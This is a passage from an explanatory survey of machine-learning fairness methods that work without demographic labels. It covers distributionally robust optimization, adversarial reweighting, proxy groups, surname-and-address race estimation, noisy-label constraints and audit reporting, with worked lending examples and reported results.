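Once the threshold η is fixed, training only has to minimize the average under the root. This average ignores losses below η and squares the excess of those above it. With η = 0.3, the first three people contribute nothing and the fourth contributes 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.09. A second model with losses of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 has an average squared excess of only 0.04, so DRO would choose it over the first. Ordinary training would choose the first model because its average loss is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the second.

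The threshold η also determines how useful the bound is. For the first model, a threshold of 0.3 gives a bound of 4.36 × 0.3 + 0.3, or about 1.61, which is more than anyone's loss. A threshold of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.9. Hashimoto and colleagues tune η, and for convex losses a binary search finds the best value. The bound is tightest when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

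### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with products such as speech recognizers, where people who get poor service leave and stop supplying data. They simulated this with two groups of equal size. Each group gained 1,000 users a round and lost existing users at a rate equal to the model's error rate for that group. A single linear classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for one group alone was right only half the time on the other.

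With ordinary training, chance made one group slightly smaller, the next model was slightly less accurate for it, and more of its members left. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and an assumed smallest group share of 0.2, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was 75% for a group that made up 1% of users.

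They also tested text autocompletion on people. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the training data and Standard American English the rest. Crowdworkers retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with a model's help, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate users staying and leaving. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for Standard American English.

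This is weaker evidence than a test in a real product would give. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and simulated the departures. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so the gain may come partly from something the training loss does not measure.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

DRO can give extra weight to any set of people with high losses, even if they have nothing in common. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restricted it to people whom a simple rule can pick out. Their method, ARL, is a game between two models. The learner predicts outcomes. The adversary sees each person's recorded features x and outcome y and computes a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. Each person's weight is then

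λ(x, y) = 1 + n × f(x, y) / Σ f,

where n is the number of people and the sum covers all of them. The learner adjusts its settings to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary adjusts f to raise it. If the adversary gives the four people above values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The 1 in the formula ensures that everyone still counts. Wan and colleagues list both ARL and DRO under constrained optimization, although neither sets a limit on a measure of unfairness.

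ARL assumes that disadvantaged people can be recognized from the recorded data. If the fourth person's features and outcome look like those of the other three, the adversary cannot single her out. This limit keeps ARL from focusing on isolated outliers, but it also prevents ARL from helping a group that the data does not distinguish from others. A more complex adversary can describe smaller groups but can also memorize outliers. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results on their small datasets with a linear adversary.

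The models were trained on three datasets without race and sex, which were used only to measure AUC within each group. The DRO results below use the threshold that gave the best overall AUC.

| | Overall AUC: ordinary | DRO | ARL | Lowest group AUC: ordinary | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.823 | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
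| Compas | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL improved the worst-off group's AUC slightly on two datasets and lowered it on Compas. The largest gain was for the smallest group in Adult, from 0.875 to 0.942. On Adult and the law school data, ARL also did better for the worst-off group than a simple method that uses group labels to give more weight to people from smaller groups. That method weights all members of a group equally, including those the model already predicts well.

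Lahoti and colleagues attribute the Compas result to noisy outcomes and to the difficulty of recognizing groups from the other data. A linear model predicted race from that data with an accuracy of 0.61 on Compas and 0.90 on Adult, but about 86% of the people in Adult are white, so guessing "white" for everyone would already give an accuracy of about 0.86. On Adult, ARL also gave high weights to all the high earners, who make up only 23% of the data, including those whom the model classified correctly. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting the shortage of high earners rather than from finding disadvantaged groups.

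### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A loss can be high because the model predicts badly for someone or because the recorded outcome is wrong, and neither method distinguishes between the two. Suppose the fourth person above repaid her loan but a clerk recorded a default. The model correctly rated her a good risk, but DRO then trains it almost entirely on her incorrect record.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping a growing share of the outcomes in Adult, with DRO set to protect groups of at least 20%. The two methods did about equally well for women until 20% of the outcomes were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's performance dropped substantially. ARL also got worse as the noise increased. Random mistakes are the easier case for ARL because they do not cluster in a region that its adversary could identify.

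Systematic mistakes in the labels cause the opposite problem. Ceccon and colleagues trained models on falsified incomes, and the models learned to predict low incomes for women. Those predictions agree with the false records, so the models' losses on women are low, and neither DRO nor ARL would give women extra weight.

### How small a group can be

A developer who doesn't know the groups might want to protect even very small ones. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, proved that this makes the model useless. For two standard losses, there is a critical group size

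ρ* = K × average probability of each applicant's least likely outcome,

where K is the number of possible outcomes. If a developer asks for protection of groups of this size or smaller, the best model gives every outcome the same probability for every applicant, which is one half for a yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose a lender can predict repayment with 85% certainty for every applicant, so ρ* is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. Of 100 applicants, about 15 turn out differently than expected. These 15 and 15 similar applicants who turned out as expected could form a group in which the features carry no information about repayment, so the best prediction is 50%. On the Adult dataset, Martinez and colleagues found that models became uninformative for the worst-served group when its assumed size was below about 0.3. No minority race in the data comes close to that share.

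Blind Pareto Fairness corrects a flaw in distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With a threshold of 0.3, DRO ignores losses of 0.3 or less, so it treats losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 the same as losses of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. It can therefore harm the first three people without helping the fourth. Blind Pareto Fairness gives each person a weight between a small minimum and 1, and the average weight must equal ρ, the chosen group size as a fraction of the population. With a minimum of 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, the person with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.97 and the other three get 0.01 each. The weighted loss is 0.682 in the first case and 0.688 in the second, so minimizing it favors the first.

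In tests on Adult with ρ = 0.15, accuracy for white and Black people was 62% and 68% with Blind Pareto Fairness, 56% and 57% with DRO, and 52% for both with ARL. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time. With ρ = 0.40, Blind Pareto Fairness and DRO both reached 80% and 88%. The tests drew each decision at random from the predicted probabilities, which lowers accuracy. They also put ARL at a disadvantage by using larger adversaries than the linear one that Lahoti and colleagues recommend.

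### Who the worst-off are

Martinez and colleagues also examined who was in the worst-served 15% of Adult under their method. The table shows the two largest racial groups.

| | Share of the data | Share of the worst-served 15% |
|---|---|---|
| White, low income | 64.2% | 43.8% |
| White, high income | 21.4% | 45.3% |
| Black, low income | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Black, high income | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Black people make up 9.6% of the data but only 5.6% of the worst-served group. High earners of all races make up about a quarter of the data and half of the worst-served group. Training for the worst-off therefore mostly helped people with high incomes, because their incomes were hard to predict.

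According to Kenfack and colleagues, Rawls proposed identifying the least advantaged by their family and class, their natural endowments and their luck in life. In classification, however, the "least advantaged" can simply be the people whom the model misclassifies. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged this limitation from the start, calling DRO unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions because the groups it protects may differ from those known to have suffered discrimination.

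*Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) trains one model across many devices that keep their own data, and protects any group above a chosen size. One argument for ignoring the familiar groups in this way is that the protection also covers groups that nobody thought of in advance, or whose makeup changes after training. In the paper's test on US employment data, the sensitive groups had about the same shares in the worst-served part of the data as in the whole, especially when the chosen size was large. This is partly automatic, since a worst-served group that includes nearly everyone must resemble the population.

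### Gaps between real groups

Improving the worst-off group's accuracy can widen the parity gap. If the lender in the running example rejects the one unqualified woman it had approved, the women's error rate and approval rate both fall from 0.40 to 0.30, so the parity gap grows from 0.30 to 0.40.

Chai, Jang and Wang tested DRO and ARL on such gaps in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (2022). They used the true labels for race, sex and age only for evaluation. The table gives their results, in percent, for predicting income on a newer version of Adult and for predicting whether annotators had called a celebrity's face attractive. The gaps are between women and men.

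| | Income: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Faces: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 81.7 | 18.6 | 26.4 |
| DRO | 82.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| ARL | 83.4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 77.1 | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| Distillation | 84.6 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 80.9 | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Chai and colleagues conclude that DRO and ARL lose accuracy without notably improving fairness. The parity gaps did barely change, but this conclusion understates the improvement in equalized odds, where both methods reduced the gap between Black and white defendants on Compas from 38 to about 30 points. The comparison also omits the accuracy of the worst-off group, which DRO and ARL are meant to improve.

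Their alternative, distillation, first trains a large "teacher" network until it overfits the data. A smaller "student" network then learns from soft labels, which mix the recorded outcome with the teacher's prediction. If an applicant repaid and the teacher gave her a 0.7 probability of repaying, an equal mix gives a soft label of 0.85. Replacing the recorded outcome with this soft label lowers the student's loss from 1.61 to 1.40 if it wrongly scores her at 0.2, and raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.43 if it correctly scores her at 0.9.

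Distillation thus reduces the influence of apparent mistakes, whereas DRO increases it, so distillation should be less sensitive to wrong records. Chai and colleagues interpret the higher loss on correct predictions as extra attention to hard cases, although in this example it pulls the score back from 0.9 toward 0.85. Distillation had the smallest equalized-odds gaps in all six of their comparisons, but it left parity gaps of 10 to 20 points. It also offers no guarantee like DRO's, which covers every group above a given size.

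### Separating disadvantage from chance

Another response to outliers is to give a group extra weight only if its error rate is too high to be due to chance. Kenfack and colleagues describe such a method, SURE, which Chakrabarti published in 2023. After each round of training, the program divides the range of each number in the model's internal representation into bins. It finds the bin where errors exceed the norm most significantly and adds the neighboring bins so that the group is not too small. Everyone in this region gets more weight in the next round, including people the model classified correctly. If no bin has significantly more errors than the norm, the next round uses ordinary training.

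Suppose the overall error rate is 10%. A bin with 4 errors among 20 people has twice that rate, but chance alone would produce at least 4 errors about 13% of the time. A bin with 40 errors among 200 people has the same error rate but would almost never arise by chance. The test removes isolated errors but not systematic ones, because a region full of wrong records also has a significantly high error rate. According to Kenfack and colleagues, SURE did better than ARL for the worst-off groups in a range of settings.

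*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. It proves a bound on how much worse the result can be than if the developer had used the true groups. The bound depends on how much the learned groups differ from the true ones in their features and outcomes, a difference that a developer without any group labels cannot measure.

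The lack of group labels also makes it hard to choose between these methods. Researchers tested them on data with known groups, such as race, sex or dialect, even though the methods did not need this information for training. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that such an evaluation is difficult in a real application without demographic data. A lender without that data can see that its model's highest losses have fallen, but it needs at least a sample of labeled applicants to find out whether women are better off.

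## Estimating unknown attributes from proxies or partial records

A lender that doesn't record its applicants' race usually has their surnames and addresses, and it may have asked some customers directly. The 2021 table has no category between "known" and "unknown", but developers can often estimate a missing attribute from such data, with varying accuracy. They can use the estimates to train a model or to measure how a finished model treats each group. How well either works depends on which people are misclassified.

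### Fairness for proxy groups

*Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) proposes using methods that need group labels with groups based on a related feature instead. For example, a university that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity could group them by surname and require similar admission rates for those groups, in the hope that the rates for the actual ethnic groups will move closer together too.

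The researchers mostly tested accurate coverage, which requires a model to give each group as many positive decisions as the group has positive outcomes. The lending model satisfies this for men (seven approved, seven qualified) but not for women (four approved, six qualified). They added a constant to each proxy group's scores after the classifiers were trained, so their experiments test post-processing rather than constrained training. The table gives the average coverage error for the true groups on test data, in percentage points.

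| True groups | Proxy groups | No correction | Correction by proxy group | Correction by true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business size | Number of photos posted by users | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 500 content providers | 100 groups by provider size | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| Sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
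| 24 languages | 35 countries | 24.02 | 25.25 | 25.31 |

The Adult results surprised the researchers, since race reveals little about sex. One possible reason is that a model can give too few positive decisions to everyone, which correcting by any grouping would fix. Equal opportunity compares each group with the whole population, so a correction that helps everyone equally does little to improve it, and the proxies barely helped on this measure. Using sex as the proxy lowered the error across racial groups only from 8.66 to 8.53, while using race itself lowered it to 4.71.

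The correction failed for languages even when it used the true groups, because many languages and countries had few examples. The error fell to nearly zero on the training data but rose on new data. When Gupta and colleagues corrected only the ten largest countries, the language error fell slightly, to 23.83.

They also worked out when a proxy can backfire. Fairness limits on the proxy groups and on the true groups each allow a region of model settings. If the two regions don't overlap, meeting the proxy limit can make the model both less accurate and less fair to the true groups. If they overlap, then under some simplifying assumptions about their shape and the loss, meeting the proxy limit never moves the model farther from the settings that satisfy both limits.

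*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) formalizes this idea by defining a proxy as good if every model the developer might train that meets the fairness limit for the proxy groups also meets it for the true groups, and vice versa, within a tolerance. Such a proxy need not identify each person's group correctly. Perfect proxies in this sense always exist for demographic parity, but finding them requires access to the true groups.

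A substitute category can also suit the task better than the legal one. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software that grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories change over time and between places.

### Race from surname and address

In the United States, the usual way to estimate race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial or ethnic groups. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the version that LinkedIn uses, which works in three steps:

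1. A census table shows what share of people with the surname s belong to each group r, written P(r | s).
2. Another census table shows what share of each group's members live in the area g, written P(g | r).
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each group and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′), where the sum covers all groups r′.

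Suppose 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and that 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 4 in 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's ZIP code. Multiplying the surname and ZIP code figures for each group gives relative weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black. Adding the ZIP code therefore raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 40% to 1.6/2.2, or about 73%.

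The BISG formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Osoba and colleagues consider this a useful simplification that is probably false. They compared BISG estimates with the race that LinkedIn members had stated. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Leaving out the address slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

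US regulators have used BISG to check for discrimination by lenders that do not know their customers' race. In one case it supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. Critics said the method exaggerated racial gaps, and some studies supported this criticism.

### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Guessed labels with the same accuracy can give very different parity gaps. Suppose the lender has to guess the sex of its twenty applicants and gets two of the ten women and two of the ten men wrong. The true parity gap is 0.30.

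| Wrong labels | Approval rate, recorded women | Approval rate, recorded men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approved women, two rejected men | 2/10 | 9/10 | 0.70 |
| One approved and one rejected person of each sex | 4/10 | 7/10 | 0.30 |
| Two rejected women, two approved men | 6/10 | 5/10 | −0.10 |

The labels are 80% accurate in every row, but the measured gap is more than twice the true one in the first row and favors women in the last. If the errors are random, they affect an average of 0.8 approved women and 1.4 approved men, and the measured gap averages 0.18. Random errors therefore make a gap look smaller, but errors related to approval can change it in either direction.

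Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed that estimates of race often produce errors of the second kind. Analysts commonly assign a person to a group if the estimated probability of membership exceeds a threshold, and leave out anyone who doesn't meet the threshold for any group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from a rich neighborhood, 70 white and 30 Black, and 100 from a poor one, 30 white and 70 Black. It approves everyone from the rich neighborhood and nobody from the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who estimates race from neighborhood and uses a threshold of 0.5 counts everyone in the rich neighborhood as white and everyone in the poor one as Black, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

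Chen and colleagues proposed weighting people by their probabilities instead. Each person in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one, and the measured gap is exactly 40 points. They proved that with enough data the weighted approval rate for a group u is off by

−E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where A is the true group, Y is the decision and Z is the information behind the estimate, in this case the neighborhood. The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than their own neighbors. It is zero here because the lender treats neighbors alike.

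Suppose instead that the lender approves 70% of white and 80% of Black applicants in the rich neighborhood, and 20% of white and 30% of Black applicants in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favor of white applicants, because more of them live in the rich neighborhood. Thresholding estimates the gap at 46 points, and weighting at about 18. If white applicants were approved more often than their Black neighbors, weighting would understate the gap.

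Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record applicants' race. They estimated race from location alone because the public data contain no surnames. Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, especially at higher thresholds. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in areas where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbors. An analyst who knows how approval rates differ by race within areas can therefore at least tell whether a weighted estimate overstates or understates the gap. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction, and weighting was nearly accurate.

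### Limits that allow for wrong labels

A developer who trains on estimated groups can meet a limit for those groups while the true groups exceed it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that a group's true rate differs from its measured rate by at most γ if the recorded groups are as large as the true ones and at most a share γ of each true group has the wrong label. With two wrong labels in ten, each approval rate can be off by 0.20 and the gap between groups by 0.40, as in the first and last rows of the table above.

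Random errors in assigning people to two groups are easy to correct for. In the lending example, they shrink the measured gap to 60% of its true size on average, so a lender that wants a true gap of at most 0.05 can limit the measured gap to 0.03. Wang and colleagues developed two methods for harder cases.

One method uses distributionally robust optimization and requires the model to meet the limit for every possible true group within distance γ of the recorded one. Suppose a model approves five of the ten recorded women and five of the ten recorded men. The measured gap is zero, but the true gap could be 0.40, so the model fails any limit below that. This protects the true groups but pushes training toward models that make the same decision for nearly everyone.

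The other method, soft group assignment, needs a small additional dataset with both recorded and true groups. From this the lender might learn that 20% of the people recorded as women are men, though not whether those men tend to be approved. At each step of training, a linear program finds the division of people into true groups that fits the known percentages and makes the model look most unfair. The model has to meet the limit even under that division. The recorded groups can also differ in kind from the true ones. For example, country of residence could stand in for the language spoken at home.

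Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Adult, with three racial groups, and on data about Taiwanese credit card customers, with three levels of education. They randomly changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels. Ordinary constrained training met the fairness limits for the recorded groups, but its violations for the true groups grew with the share of wrong labels. Both robust methods met the limits for the true groups on average at every noise level. They also made more prediction errors than ordinary constrained training, and distributionally robust optimization made the most. With correct labels, the limits raised the error rate on Adult only from 14.5% to 14.6%, so most of the added error came from guarding against wrong labels. The experiments used only random label errors, so they do not show how much accuracy the methods lose when label errors depend on the outcome, although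 the guarantees cover that case.

### Groups recorded for some people

If a lender knows the sex of some applicants, it can train a second classifier to predict the sex of the others. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, found that existing fairness methods did worse on partly labeled data than training without a fairness term. They propose using the predicted group only where the second classifier is confident and assigning a random group otherwise.

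The earlier example suggests why assigning random labels can help. A classifier's wrong guesses tend to follow features such as income or occupation, which are also related to approval, so they can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Random labels are unrelated to approval and only weaken the signal. Jung and colleagues proved that their rule gives better fairness than using the best guess for everyone.

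*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, 2023) applies the fairness constraint only to the people whose predicted group is most certain. On five datasets, this gave a significantly better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than using an ordinary classifier's group predictions. Applying the constraint to people whose group was uncertain could make the trade-off worse.

Both methods rely on the people who are easiest to classify, and these people may not be typical. In the mortgage data of Chen and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants who still had labels lived in places where one group made up more than 90% of the population, and the gap between groups among these applicants was larger than the true gap. A model could likewise meet a fairness limit for people whose race is easy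 to guess but exceed it for people in mixed neighborhoods. A developer can check for this with a random sample of people whose groups are on record.

### Bounds from two incomplete datasets

Sometimes no dataset contains both the decisions and the sensitive attribute. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupation, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. Many joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity fit both datasets. The method calculates the fairness measure for each and reports the lowest and highest values.

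Suppose the lender knows each applicant's type of job, and census data show how many people in each type are women:

| Type of job | Applicants | Approved (lender's data) | Women (census data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Care | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The lender rejected only two technical applicants, so it approved at least one of the three women with technical jobs and possibly all three. Among care applicants, it approved between zero and three women. The total number of approved women is therefore between one and six, so the parity gap could range from 0.90 to −0.10. If approval is unrelated to sex within each type of job, the expected number of approved women is 4.5 and the gap is 0.20. The true number is four, and the true gap is 0.30.

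Ramineni and colleagues simulated 25,000 such cases. The range always contained the true value, but for the parity gap it was 0.57 wide on average. When the average of all the possible values was used as the estimate, its errors averaged almost zero over all cases, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard deviation matters more for a single lender, because errors in opposite directions cancel only over many cases.

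Even wide bounds can show that a model fails a fairness rule. In a test on Adult, every possible ratio of women's to men's positive rates was below 80%, the EEOC's rule of thumb, so the researchers could tell that the model failed without linking anyone's sex to a prediction. Assuming that sex is unrelated to the other features within each category gave a ratio that was off by 0.047 on Adult, while the same assumption for race gave almost exactly the right ratio on Compas. The bounding experiments used only three yes-or-no variables, and computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

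### What an audit should report

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that compare several fairness methods and recommend one. The experiments used four prediction tasks from US census surveys and hid 20% to 100% of the group labels from the methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when all labels were present and Tomar reran the audit with only the random seed changed.

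The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rerun also drew different people from the data, while the missing-label comparison kept the same people. Still, they show that a reader needs to know how unstable the audit already was to interpret the 37.3%. When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but two of the five methods then produced the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

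Tomar therefore proposes that every audit disclose nine things:

- The methods compared, the rule for choosing between them, and which of them make identical predictions.
- How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels, how many people have labels, and whether some groups are more likely to lack them.
- The gaps for combinations of attributes, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is and how often it changes between runs.

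New York City's Local Law 144 already requires part of this. The bias audits it mandates for automated hiring tools must report selection ratios by sex, race, and the two combined, as well as the number of people whose category is unknown. Tomar knows of no standard that requires auditors to report identical predictions, rerun results, or changes in which group is worst off.

Tomar's experiments hid labels from the methods but used them to measure the results. An auditor who has to estimate race for that measurement faces the additional errors that Chen and colleagues describe. The auditor should report the estimation method and how far off the measured gap might be.

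### Measurement at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses estimated race to measure racial gaps in its ranking systems. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, and they are not representative of the rest. Osoba and colleagues therefore combine the survey answers with BISG probabilities and weight members as Chen and colleagues proposed. Airbnb and Meta also measure disparities with estimated race.

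Two LinkedIn teams share the work so that neither sees all the data. One holds the race probabilities and the other the ranking results. First, the software randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be sure what a member answered, and slightly lowers very high probabilities. The teams then match their records through encrypted member numbers. The first team multiplies the encrypted results by the probabilities and adds them up, using an encryption scheme that allows this without decryption. The second team decrypts only the totals for each group. Osoba and colleagues report that testing the two-team software took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable system run by one team.

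They tested a system that ranks members for cases where Black, Hispanic and Native American members turned out to be more relevant than the people ranked just above them, or the reverse, and found no statistically significant bias. In a system that recommends items, recommendation quality did not differ significantly between six racial groups. But every group's quality score was below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the measurement left out people outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

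These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. The confidence intervals reflect the limited sample but not the errors in BISG. Many people have surnames and addresses that fit several groups, and counting each person partly toward each group shrinks the measured gaps. Suppose the lender's estimates gave women an average probability of 0.7 of being women and men an average of 0.3, and those probabilities were unrelated to approval within each sex. The weighted approval rates would be 0.49 and 0.61, and the gap of 0.30 would appear as 0.12.

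## Methods that fit the categories badly, and other ways to sort them

The 22 entries in the 2021 table refer to 20 different works. Wan and colleagues note that other researchers call a penalty a soft constraint. Wan and colleagues instead list penalties under regularization and reserve constrained optimization for hard constraints. By this definition, several entries are in the wrong row.

### Penalties and limits in the wrong rows

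Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the reductions approach from yes-or-no decisions to predicted quantities, such as a student's first-year grades or a borrower's risk of default. Wan and colleagues list this work under regularization, but it uses limits. For demographic parity, the prediction f(X) must satisfy

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ εₐ

for every group a and every threshold z. This is a strict requirement. In the "squeezed" case from the discussion of penalties, all women score 0.49 and all men 0.51. At z = 0.50, the share above the threshold is zero among women and one half overall, so the model breaks any limit below 0.5, although the Wasserstein distance between the groups is only 0.02.

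There are infinitely many thresholds, so the method rounds the predictions to a grid. With two groups and 20 grid points, the requirement becomes 80 inequalities, and the rounding changes the measured loss by at most 0.05. It then finds a randomized predictor by solving a series of ordinary weighted training problems. Agarwal and colleagues also offer bounded group loss, which caps each group's average loss at a level ζ. If no model can meet the cap for some group, they recommend collecting more data on that group or finding features that predict its outcomes better.

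The entry would be correct if "regularization" included every method that at some step minimizes a weighted sum of loss and unfairness. The reductions approach does this in each round, with the multipliers as weights. But so does the subgroup game of Kearns and colleagues, which the table lists as constrained. The entry may be a mix-up with the similarly titled work by Berk and colleagues, which uses penalties.

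Counterfactual logit pairing has the opposite problem. Sahaj Garg and colleagues published it in 2019 for classifiers of text, and Wan and colleagues list it under constrained optimization. For each text x, the developer makes a copy x′ that mentions a different group, and training adds a fixed weight times

|g(x) − g(x′)|

to the loss, where g is the logit, the score before conversion to a probability. Suppose a filter for abusive comments gives "I am a gay man" a 60% probability of being abusive and "I am a straight man" 20%. The logits are 0.41 and −1.39, so at a weight of 0.1 the pair adds 0.18 to the loss. Nothing limits the difference, which can remain large if the weight is low.

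The survey's text describes logit pairing as a term that penalizes this difference. It calls logit pairing similar to a method that reduces the direct effect of the sensitive attribute by penalizing differences between real and counterfactual people, which the table lists under regularization. If the column described the definition of fairness, logit pairing would belong under constraints, because counterfactual fairness requires two predictions to be equal. But demographic parity also requires two rates to be equal, so every penalty for demographic parity would have to move there too.

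The original counterfactual fairness method is in the same row as logit pairing, and its training has no constraint either. Kusner and colleagues built predictors only from information that the sensitive attribute does not influence. If their causal model is right, every predictor built this way is counterfactually fair, however it is trained. This can reasonably be called a hard constraint, but it applies to the model's inputs.

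### Worst-case training without a limit

Neither distributionally robust optimization (DRO) nor adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) limits how unfair a model can be, though Wan and colleagues list both as constrained. DRO does contain a constraint, but it only limits how much the reweighted populations can differ from the real one. The model's worst-case loss has no limit.

The best argument for classifying max-min training as a hard constraint comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who point out that capping every group's loss is equivalent, by Lagrangian duality, to minimizing the worst group's loss while keeping the overall loss low. The equivalence holds only for the right cap. Suppose one model has error rates of 0.40 for women and 0.20 for men, and another has 0.34 and 0.30. If the groups are the same size, the average error is 0.30 for the first model and 0.32 for the second. Max-min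 training picks the second model because its worst group has a lower error rate. A cap of 0.35 also selects the second model, but a cap of 0.45 allows both, so the first is chosen for its lower average. A cap of 0.30 excludes both. A developer who uses max-min training doesn't choose a cap and learns how high the worst group's error is only after training, as with a penalty.

DRO and ARL would also belong in this row if "constrained" covered every objective that can be rewritten with a constraint, because max-min training is equivalent to minimizing a number t subject to every group's loss being at most t. But that definition would also cover all the penalties, since minimizing L + ηR is equivalent to minimizing L + ηt subject to R ≤ t. The column would then no longer distinguish penalties from constraints.

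Kenfack and colleagues describe DRO as a reweighting approach because it gives more weight to people with high losses. A third training scheme for reweighting, alongside penalties and hard constraints, would suit DRO, ARL and BiFair. As Kenfack and colleagues describe it, BiFair, a method by Ozdayi and colleagues, trains a model on weighted examples and adjusts the weights to make the resulting model as fair as possible to the people whose group is on record. It uses neither a fixed penalty on the model nor a stated limit.

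### Known attributes that nobody needs

Wan and colleagues list the similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues as needing a known sensitive attribute. But a lender that already has a measure of how similar applicants are can apply the rule without knowing anyone's sex. Wang and colleagues therefore consider individual fairness well suited to cases where demographic data is missing.

The lender would need the attribute in two situations. One is when the distance depends on it, for example to correct test scores for past disadvantage. The other is when the lender compares only people from different groups, which is how Wan and colleagues illustrate the rule. The original rule applies to all 190 pairs in the running example, but only 100 of them consist of a woman and a man, and the lender has to know the applicants' sex to pick those out.

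Logit pairing is also hard to classify by whether the sensitive attribute is known. The developer needs a list of words that refer to groups and a way to swap them, but does not need to know who wrote the comment, because the attribute belongs to the people mentioned in the text.

The goal column also has a doubtful entry. The only method under "beyond" matches submitted papers to reviewers. It maximizes the total fit between papers and reviewers, under the constraints that each paper's reviewers have enough combined expertise and each reviewer has a reasonable workload. Wan and colleagues describe each paper as an individual, but their table lists the method under disparate impact, their category for groups, which would be right only if each paper counted as a group of one.

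Other problems in the table are clerical. The "convex-concave" entry cites a general work on optimization instead of the 2016 fairness method by Zafar and colleagues that uses the technique. Two entries on subgroup fairness cite the same work. A clustering method that Wan and colleagues explain at length is missing, although it imposes a hard constraint that every cluster contain a minimum proportion of each group. The method first forms small balanced sets called fairlets and then clusters those sets. If each fairlet pairs one woman with one man, every cluster will be half women.

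### What later methods do with the blanks

Without the "beyond" column, the three questions allow twelve combinations. The 2021 table lists methods for six of them, but methods also exist for most of the other six.

| Goal | Scheme | Attribute | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Penalty | Unknown | FairRF, penalties on explanations |
| Individuals | Penalty | Unknown | The similarity rule with a penalty for violations |
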